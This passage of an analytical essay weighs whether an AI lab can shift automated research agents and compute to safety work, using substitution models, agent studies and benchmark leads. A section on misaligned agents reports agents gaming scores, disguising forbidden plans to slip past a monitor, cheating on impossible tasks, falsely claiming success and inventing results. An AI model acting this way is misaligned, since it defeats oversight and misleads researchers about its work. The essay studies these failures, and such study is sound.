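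Finally, a rival might use a temporary advantage to stop others from catching up. It could buy up scarce chips, lock in the largest customers or break into other labs' systems. No delay formula covers this, because a lab that has been shut out may never finish. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between labs could turn into large differences in effective capability and power. In the worked example, the slowed lab is at 0.71 when its rival finishes, and the rival would have AI that beats top human experts 39 days before the slowed lab. Whether 39 days is enough to shut out the slowed lab depends on how fast such an AI can act in the world and how well that lab has protected its chips, contracts and computers. If the slowed lab diverts labor to safety only during the first six months, the rival's lead falls to 8 days.

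## Are AI researchers in surplus because experiments limit progress?

The delay estimates so far assume that a lab moves agents and experiment compute together. It might lose less by moving only the agents. Suppose a lab's agents propose 1,000 experiments a week and the lab has the compute to run 100. If it moves a third of those agents to safety, the rest will still propose about 670, and the lab will still run 100. The only loss is that the best 100 of 670 proposals may be worse than the best 100 of 1,000. On this argument, moving the agents would barely slow capability research, because progress depends on how many experiments the lab can run, and more agents don't increase that number.

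The argument fails if agents can make up for missing compute. They might choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, or learn from a small test what used to require a large one. In that case, every agent the lab moves to safety slows its capability research.

### How much a missing agent matters

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, each input limits what the other can do. Above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. The standard formula with a constant elasticity is:

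research output = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experiment compute, L is research labor and α is the weight on experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^α × L^(1−α), which Davidson and Houlden use in their feedback model.

Suppose a lab has ten units of labor for each unit of experiment compute, and the two have equal weights. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1.82. Removing 30 percent of the labor lowers output to 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/7) = 1.75, a loss of about 4 percent. The loss is small because even unlimited labor would only raise output to 2. The same cut reduces output by 16 percent if σ is 1, and by 23 percent if σ is 2.

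The elasticity makes such a difference only because labor is plentiful in this example. The table shows how much output a lab loses when it removes 30 percent of its labor, for different starting amounts:

| Units of labor per unit of experiment compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 4% | 13% | 16% | 23% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 7% | 16% | 29% |

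When a lab has one unit each of labor and experiments, the two matter equally, and how well one replaces the other makes almost no difference. Automation pushes labs toward the bottom row. The leading labs employ thousands of researchers, but in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level agents cost about as much to run as today's systems.

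Replacing research compute with research output in Gan's takeoff model converts these losses into months of delay. A lab that has ten units of labor and gives up 30 percent of them finishes about a week late if σ is 0.5, one month late if σ is 1, and a month and a half late if σ is 2. If it also gives up 30 percent of its experiment compute, it finishes two months late in all three cases.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

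*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs respond by shifting heavily toward compute, then compute and researchers are good substitutes, so they compared each lab's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method.

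Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test that uses 1 percent of the compute of a frontier training run gets bigger as those runs grow. If computing power becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, each of these tests costs 100 times as much. After accounting for this growth, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

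The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute rather than people. Measured against the falling price of compute, this suggests that labs readily replaced people with compute, but measured against the rising price of experiments, it suggests that labs kept paying for experiments because researchers couldn't take their place. For the lab with ten units of labor, losing 30 percent of the labor would reduce output by 24 percent under the first estimate and not at all under the second.

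Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the second regression, so the near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is not evidence for that estimate.

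The one-third ratio may be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90 percent. The definitions may differ. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main one, but a value below 1 would mean that labor and compute limit each other. However, 0.89 is too close to 1 to distinguish the two with this data.

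### The case against a tight bottleneck

Tom Davidson had already argued that compute is a looser constraint than skeptics think, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. Epoch AI had cited an estimate that σ between labor and physical capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. With equal weights, that value would limit AI software progress to about six times its current pace, no matter how many brilliant AI researchers a lab added. Davidson finds any limit below 10 times implausible and has doubts about limits below 30 times. His own guess is that σ lies between about 0.83, which gives a limit of 32 times, and 1, which gives no limit.

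Davidson argues partly that factory data are a poor guide to AI research. The data typically cover about twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, while automation could change that ratio in AI research by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the lab's best rather than its median. This seems to be the closest any survey of researchers comes to asking whether experiments limit progress, but it asked about talent rather than compute. Participants in a workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, including staff from frontier labs, listed compute as one possible bottleneck and reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or plateau.

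Davidson also responds to the claim that only near-frontier experiments count. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero, though σ could still be somewhat below 1.

Davidson's aim was to show that an intelligence explosion is possible, but his argument also implies that a lab loses more research output when it diverts agents to safety. If extra agents would speed up research enormously, the lab has none to spare. Within his range, the lab with ten units of labor loses 13 to 16 percent of its output when it gives up 30 percent of its agents.

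Work published in 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed and depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from a small test about what works at the frontier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1, but that elasticity is between research tasks, and the model omits experiment compute.

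Two small academic experiments suggest a different kind of surplus, in which AI agents have more compute than they can use well. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents did no better on eight projects when given faster chips, and their average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes the weak results to poor experiment design rather than a lack of compute. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents that were improving other models used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as a baseline. The extra tokens helped on easier math and coding tests. On hard competition problems, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance.

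Results from small setups suggest that agents can run out of good ideas before they run out of chips, though this may not hold for the best agents inside a frontier lab. If it does, more agents of the same kind would add little to capability research, and probably just as little to any safety research that depends on good ideas.

### Agents use chips that could run experiments

A lab with too many agents can shut some down and use their chips for experiments instead of moving the agents to safety research. If it moves them, it gives up whatever those experiments would have found.

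This loss can be large. Suppose σ is 0.5, the lab has ten units of labor, and its agents use half of its research compute. Moving 30 percent of the agents to safety lowers capability output by 4 percent. Using the same chips for experiments would have raised it by 21 percent, so capability output is 20 percent lower than it could have been.

If the agents use only 5 percent of research compute, the objection no longer holds. Shutting down 30 percent of them would increase experiment compute by less than 2 percent. Even with that extra compute, output would fall by about 2 percent, so the lab would do better to keep the agents running.

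No lab publishes how much of its research compute runs agents, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on agents' share of research spending. OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase in its coding agents' share of research compute. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have been 1 percent or less at the start, but by July 2026 it could have been almost anything. Cunningham and colleagues think agents probably still cost labs much less than staff or experiments do.

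A lab can still move a large fraction of its agents without giving up many experiments if the agents take little compute to run. But then moving them frees very little compute. If agents use 5 percent of research compute, moving 30 percent of them frees only 1.5 percent of that compute.

### A lab that allocates well has no idle agents

A sensible lab wouldn't let a surplus build up. It would move chips from agents to experiments until an extra chip would add the same amount to its research in either use. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which output rises when the lab adds one percent more of that input. With ten units of labor and a σ of 0.5, one percent more labor raises output by 0.09 percent, so the lab would run its agents on 9 percent of its research compute.

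The next table applies this rule to a lab that has ten units of labor, all from agents, and moves 30 percent of them to safety. The last column shows what the lab would lose if it instead took the same amount of compute proportionally from agents and experiments.

| σ | Share of research compute that runs agents | Research compute moved | Output lost, agents only | Output lost, proportional mix |
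|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 76% | 23% | 23% | 23% |

At a σ of 0.5, moving agents to safety slows capabilities research only slightly because it moves so little compute. If a lab already divides its compute well between agents and experiments, moving only agents slows that research at least as much per chip as moving a mix of the two.

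The same reasoning applies to Whitfill and Wu, who infer σ from labs' spending by assuming that labs buy the cheapest combination of researchers and compute. Their low estimate is valid only if that assumption holds, so it can't show that labs are wasting researchers. OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its agents' share of research compute 100-fold if it thought they were idle, though it may have misjudged their value.

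A lab could still have a temporary surplus of AI researchers after each big model improvement. A new model can multiply the lab's research labor within days, and the lab may need longer to rearrange its clusters and work out which experiments to run. Forethought cites an idea from the economist Charles Jones that inputs replace each other poorly in the short run, because firms need time to find methods that suit a new mix. Davidson thinks very fast AI researchers could make these adjustments in days or weeks, so the surplus might not last long enough for a serious safety project.

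### Safety research needs experiments too

If agents in capability research are waiting for experiments, they may have to wait in safety research as well. A team that wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest has to train models with it. As in capability research, a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

In Gan's baseline, safety research has one tenth as much compute as capability research. Suppose both have the same mix of agents and experiments and the same σ. Moving 30 percent of the capability agents to safety then quadruples the number of safety agents. The table compares this with moving the same amount of compute and letting safety teams split it between agents and experiments in the same proportions as before.

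| σ | Gain in safety output, agents only | Gain in safety output, same compute as a mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% |
| 1 | 100% | 150% |
| 2 | 210% | 228% |

When σ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of safety agents increases safety research by only 7 percent, and even an unlimited number would increase it by 10 percent. If capability research works the same way, the agents it can most easily spare would add the least to safety research. The lab would do better to move a small block of agents and experiment compute together, which would increase safety research by 27 percent and reduce capability research by 2.7 percent.

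The surplus argument is stronger if some safety work needs many agents and few experiments. Agents could check other agents' transcripts for sabotage, review code before the lab uses it, search for security holes or write test scenarios. This work mostly requires running finished models rather than training new ones. Toner and colleagues report that labs already use models on a massive scale to judge the output of other models, including for safety training. A lab could use spare agents for such tasks even if σ in capability research is low. There seems to be no public estimate of how much safety research is of this kind, or of how much experiment compute the rest needs.

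### What a lab could measure

Before it diverts agents, a lab needs to know how much its own capability research slows when it takes agents away and how much its safety research gains when it adds them. It doesn't need to settle the debate about σ first.

The best evidence would come from random assignment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, and note that this would be cheaper with AI labor than with human labor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomizing compute budgets. For a lab with ten units of labor, the formula predicts very different results depending on σ. Doubling the agents at fixed experiment compute raises output by 5 percent if σ is 0.5, 41 percent if it is 1, and 73 percent if it is 2. Doubling experiment compute with the same agents raises output by 83, 41 and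 21 percent for the same values of σ.

Measuring output is the hard part, because a month may be too short to tell whether an idea was any good. For a quicker estimate, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they are the people who decide how compute is allocated.

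Queue times for experiments are easy to record, but they can exaggerate how much compute limits research. If teams pay nothing for compute, their agents can fill any queue with weak ideas. A lab could check for this by running a random sample of the experiments at the back of the queue. If they are nearly as useful as those at the front, compute is holding research back. If they are mostly worthless, the lab is short of good ideas, and more chips won't help much.

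A lab could also check its records to see how often a method that won in a small test won again at full scale. If small tests usually predict full-scale results, Whitfill and Wu's first version is closer to the truth, and agents are valuable to capability research. If only near-frontier tests do, the second version is closer, and the lab can spare more agents.

Outsiders can't do any of this without data from the labs. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by humans. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among humans, experiments and agents. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies hold this data. IFP wants labs to voluntarily publish a breakdown of their compute by task. To decide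 whether to move automated research labor to safety, a lab would need the same figures for its safety teams.

The lab could begin with a month-long trial. It would move 30 percent of the agents on randomly chosen capability teams to randomly chosen safety teams, without changing the capability teams' experiment compute. If the agents are in surplus, the capability teams will hardly slow down. If they aren't, those teams might lose about a fifth of a month's work.

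## What does the diverted labor achieve?

AI agents can already do useful safety research when a test can score the result. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, agents found ways to reduce all ten of the model failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Agents did much worse in another study from the same summer, where they had to judge the quality of their own research. Both studies relied mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the kind of work probably explains much of the difference. A lab that gives up months of capability research for safety can expect good results from safety work that a test can score and perhaps very little from the rest.

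### Fixing failures that a test can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents one failure each to fix in a small open model. Each run worked like this:

1. Four other agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Each of the five agents proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
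3. An AI monitor read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The agents then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes. If a model starts at 40 percent on a test and reaches 70 percent, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests scores 40 percent, while an ordinary average would give 57 percent. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's performance in general knowledge,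 math or following instructions.

The agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on a test they had never seen, for all ten failures. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits with Petri, a tool that tests models through simulated conversations, there was less of the bad behavior in almost every case. But when agents worked against only one test, their improvements did not generalize. A lab therefore needs several good tests of a failure before it can assign agents to fix it.

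The gains varied a lot. Anthropic highlights the result on deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap. On sycophancy, two runs with the full set-up closed only 23 and 29 percent.

In a test closer to what a frontier lab would need, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's alignment score on Petri to 65 percent. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. That is a strong result for a dataset of about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the audit that produced the score.

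### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans never got to see how their ideas performed. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so luck inflates their score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. Some of those ideas might have worked after a round of revision, and researchers at frontier labs might have had better ones. Chen and colleagues conclude only that humans should choose or build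 the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

The agents cost only about $4 an hour each to run, though, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. A 48-hour run with five agents cost at most $960, not counting the chips that trained the target models. That is less than one researcher earned in eight hours. At that price, running the agents on all ten failures costs less than $10,000, so a lab hardly needs to divert anything to get this kind of work done. Trials on frontier models would cost far more, but a shortage of good tests may limit the work before a shortage of compute does.

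Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents much either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. When tests define the goal, a lab may not need an experienced researcher to direct every team of agents.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles what it was built for. For each project, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

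The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. On the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to redesign the experiments. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. This is bad news for a lab considering a diversion, because it suggests that more compute wouldn't have rescued the research.

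Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, although that agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

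Skeptics can also underestimate the agents. Before the experiments, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. The persona project found that training a model on a misaligned style of speech did not make it misaligned more broadly, a minor result of interest to safety researchers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with stronger models, which could quickly change this assessment.

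### Which safety work can agents take on?

In a 2025 essay on whether AI can safely automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. Some tasks have a metric to improve, while others resemble normal science, where experiments can support or undermine a claim. Conceptual research is the hardest to automate, because experiments and formal proofs don't help much and people can only think about whether it is right. Einstein's theory of relativity wouldn't count as conceptual research in this sense, since others could test its predictions.

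By this standard, agents can already do a fair amount of safety work:

| Safety work | How a lab can check it | What agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure | Several tests, including one the agents never see | Find fixes with little human help |
| Training a strong model with a weaker model's supervision | The strong model's performance | Outperform human researchers, according to Anthropic |
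| Looking for misuse in model transcripts | Known cases and human spot checks | Routine work at leading labs |
| Open-ended experiments | Review by experts | The engineering, but not yet publishable research |
| Deciding whether a new model is safe | Judgment, with no safe way to try and fail | Supply evidence for humans to weigh |

Several studies support the upper rows. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to some jailbreaks. The result on weak supervision comes from a separate Anthropic study. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that before coding agents took off in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using models to monitor other models' reasoning and spot misuse.

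Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the lower rows. He expects that agents doing experimental safety research will improve the methods for checking AI work, which would help labs automate conceptual research later. Commercial pressure should also help, because many industries want AI to do work that is hard to check.

Replies to the essay challenged this step, one of them with an example from biology. Two methods for timing how quickly a brain chemical is reabsorbed gave answers of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the measurements would confirm both numbers. According to the reply, one method didn't measure what its users thought it did. Somebody had to notice that false assumption, and a safety test could contain the same kind of hidden error. Carlsmith answered that once an AI proposes an explanation like this, people can usually test it. But if an AI reports that a paper has no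 such error, people can't easily confirm that it didn't miss one.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the greatest danger arises when a lab combines its evidence into a judgment that a new model is safe. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but could miss it once in ten if they share the same blind spot. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, so a lab could collect far more evidence and become more confident without better grounds.

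Capability research has less of this problem, because a lab can usually measure whether a new method makes a model stronger. A lab that diverts labor to safety therefore moves some agents from work with good feedback to work with poor feedback. Carlsmith, too, thinks it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate.

### Work that a misaligned agent could spoil

The discussion so far has assumed that the agents are honest but fallible. An agent that secretly pursues its own goals could sabotage safety research or hold back its best ideas. Sabotaged safety research could look like a success, whereas the lab would probably notice sabotaged capability research because its models wouldn't be improving.

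Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheats became a reported method. But the figure covers only cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

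AI agents seem to be more dishonest on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 percent of the time. Large teams may make this worse, since Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A lab that moves thousands of agents to safety should probably start them on tasks with hidden tests and assign some of them to monitor the others.

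### Why more agents bring less and less

Even if the agents are honest and capable, each additional one will help less than the one before, because experiment compute and several other things that safety research needs can run short.

Human attention is one constraint. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because experts needed days to grade the work. At an hour each, one full-time reviewer would need about 40 weeks to read the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study. Chen and colleagues avoided most of that reading by using test scores, but conceptual work has no comparable filter. Carlsmith suggests letting agents continue while humans review the results and step in only when they find a problem. The agents then don't have to wait, but they may build on a mistake for weeks.

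Extra agents may also repeat each other's ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. Scores still rose, so the repetition may matter little for tasks where small refinements are enough.

Some steps also have to happen in order. Each agent in the main test completed about 30 scored trials per run, learning from earlier results. If every trial took three days, 30 in a row would take three months. More agents would let the lab run more sequences of trials at once, but wouldn't shorten any one of them. Chen and colleagues expect this problem to grow, since harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

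Finally, safety teams need new models to study. Some failures may be so rare in today's models that no one has built a test for them, but become dangerous in a successor. A lab that slows capability research gives its safety teams more time with each model but also makes them wait longer for the next one.

Gan's takeoff model puts diminishing returns into one equation. If *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety, then:

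pace of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Gan assumes that half of the learning at the baseline share of 5 percent needs no dedicated compute. It might come from studying models already in use, for example. Gan also assumes that the other half grows with the square root of dedicated compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles it. Gan offers no data for either assumption. The next table applies both to a lab that takes the extra compute from capability research.

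| Safety share | Delay (months) | Increase in pace of safety learning | Increase in total learning by the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 21% | 25% |
| 15% | 1.3 | 37% | 46% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 62% | 89% |
| 30% | 4.1 | 72% | 112% |

Total learning rises faster than the pace of learning because the slowed lab has more months to learn. Six times the safety compute slightly more than doubles what the lab knows when takeoff ends. The first five points yield about 1.5 times as much learning per month of delay as the later ones.

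The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, a case Gan also tests, doubling the compute speeds up learning by only 4 percent. The model also assumes that safety research works, so it can't provide evidence that it does. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, based on a judgment by the AI Futures Project. At that rate, about eight months of baseline safety research halves the risk at any given level of capability. This may be far too optimistic if most of the remaining work is conceptual.

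### Safety work that also speeds up capability

Spillover is a gain in capability or product quality from safety work. The ten failures in the main test include making unsupported claims, hiding uncertainty, and exploiting loopholes in a task. All three make a model a worse research assistant. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, for instance, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent had to catch the errors. A safety team that reduced such errors would help the lab's capability researchers, and customers would probably pay for the improvement.

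Spillover from safety research to capability research reduces the delay a diversion causes. With Gan's spillover of 0.2, moving five percentage points of compute from capability research to safety delays the lab by 14 days instead of 18. If the spillover were 0.5, halving the research share would delay the lab by 1.6 months instead of 4.1. Nobody seems to have measured the spillover, and it surely differs between projects.

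The same gains bring dangerous capabilities closer. If safety researchers taught agents to judge open-ended research well, they would remove one of the main obstacles to automated capability research. Someone could even use the set-up in Chen and colleagues' study for capability research by replacing its safety tests with capability tests. The code is public, so rivals could do this too.

A lab that wants safety to gain on capability therefore has a reason to prefer work with little spillover, but such work also delays the lab the most. Searching agents' transcripts for sabotage looks like a good candidate, though it has some spillover because a lab that can catch sabotage can let its agents run capability experiments with less supervision.

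## How large are the leads between labs?

In September 2026, the top lab was less than two months ahead of its closest rival on public benchmarks, and roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese lab. Even the smaller lead would allow a modest diversion of compute from research. In Gan's takeoff model, a lab that is 1.7 months ahead could cut research from 50 to about 37 percent of its compute and still finish level with a rival at full speed. Halving its research would require a lead of 4.1 months.

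But public benchmarks cover only the models that outsiders can test. The lab's real lead could be months longer, or the lab could already be behind.

### From index points to months

Most of these figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring, to estimate a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, which averaging their results couldn't do because no model is tested on every benchmark. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

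To turn a gap in points into months, divide it by the pace of progress:

months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

In September 2026, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 165. Epoch estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At that rate, the two-point gap equals 1.7 months of progress. At Epoch's earlier estimate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, it equals 1.6 months.

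A two-point difference between labs may be noise, because the scores are imprecise. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points on either side of its score. Converting points to months also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. Before April 2024 it gained about 8 points a year, so two points would have been a three-month lead.

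The table uses Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026, before it had rated Astra or Fable 5.1. As a check that doesn't rely on the average pace, the last column shows the time between each model's release and that of the first model to score at least as high.

| Lab | Best rated model | Score | Months behind Anthropic, at 14 points a year | Months after the frontier reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
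| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

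The two methods agree to within a month, so the conversion works reasonably well. But a small gap in scores can misrepresent a lab's position. Google appears to be almost five months behind because its best-rated model came from Flash, its line of faster, cheaper models. By November it had released Gemini 4 Carbon, which led a rival scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and overtook it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

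The ECI frontier has also risen since September, to 174 according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. That is seven points above Astra's September score, a gain that would take six months at the usual pace. But 174 is still within the range of 165 to 175 that Epoch's trend gives for early December, so it isn't clear evidence that progress has sped up. If progress has sped up, each point of a lead now represents less time.

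### How often first place changes

GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for roughly a year. From February 2024 to June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of any model since GPT-4, for a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

Those figures make the race look more open than it was, because a lab often replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. Google took first place twice, for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days late that year. OpenAI then regained the lead with GPT-5.2 Pro, the first of four record models in a row, and kept it for six months until Fable 5 overtook it. Globaia counts 12 changes of lead between labs since GPT-4 came out in March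 2023.

How long a lab stays first is also a poor measure of its lead. A lab can stay first for six months by releasing a slightly better model whenever a rival gets close, without ever being more than a few weeks ahead.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the leading US labs keep their best models closed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points from January to late May 2026. The average was three months from 2023 to October 2025.

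An eight-point gap should correspond to a lag of nearly seven months, but Epoch's estimate is four because of how it decides whether an open model has caught up with an older closed one. It recalculates the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark data and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of them, so a model that is probably still worse can pass. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months. A lab planning to use its lead for safety work might sensibly assume four months, because that figure allows for the chance that a rival is closer than its score suggests.

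According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed US ones by four to 14 months from 2023 to 2025, with an average of seven. This gap overlaps with the one between open and closed models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored about as well as the best models had in March, a lag of about four months. Astra's release in September then widened the gap to Kimi K3 from about 5 points to 10, which is equivalent to eight months at the usual pace of progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, puts the gap at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

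Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, estimates that US systems are at least several months ahead. It argues that tighter export controls and action against copying could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic is lobbying for those measures, so its forecast deserves some caution.

A US lab that diverts research labor to safety on its own has a lead of only a month or two over its nearest rival, another US lab. It therefore can't rely on the US lead over China, however long that is. The lead over China would matter if the US labs slowed down together.

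### What public scores miss

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's best model on the index, Claude Opus 4.7, was at 155.9, so OpenAI appeared to be five months ahead. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic took first place with Fable 5. Anthropic was probably closer behind in April than it appeared, because it already had Mythos Preview, a powerful model that it gave only to selected partners that month. Epoch's list of rated models doesn't include Mythos Preview.

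Labs kept holding models back through the rest of the year:

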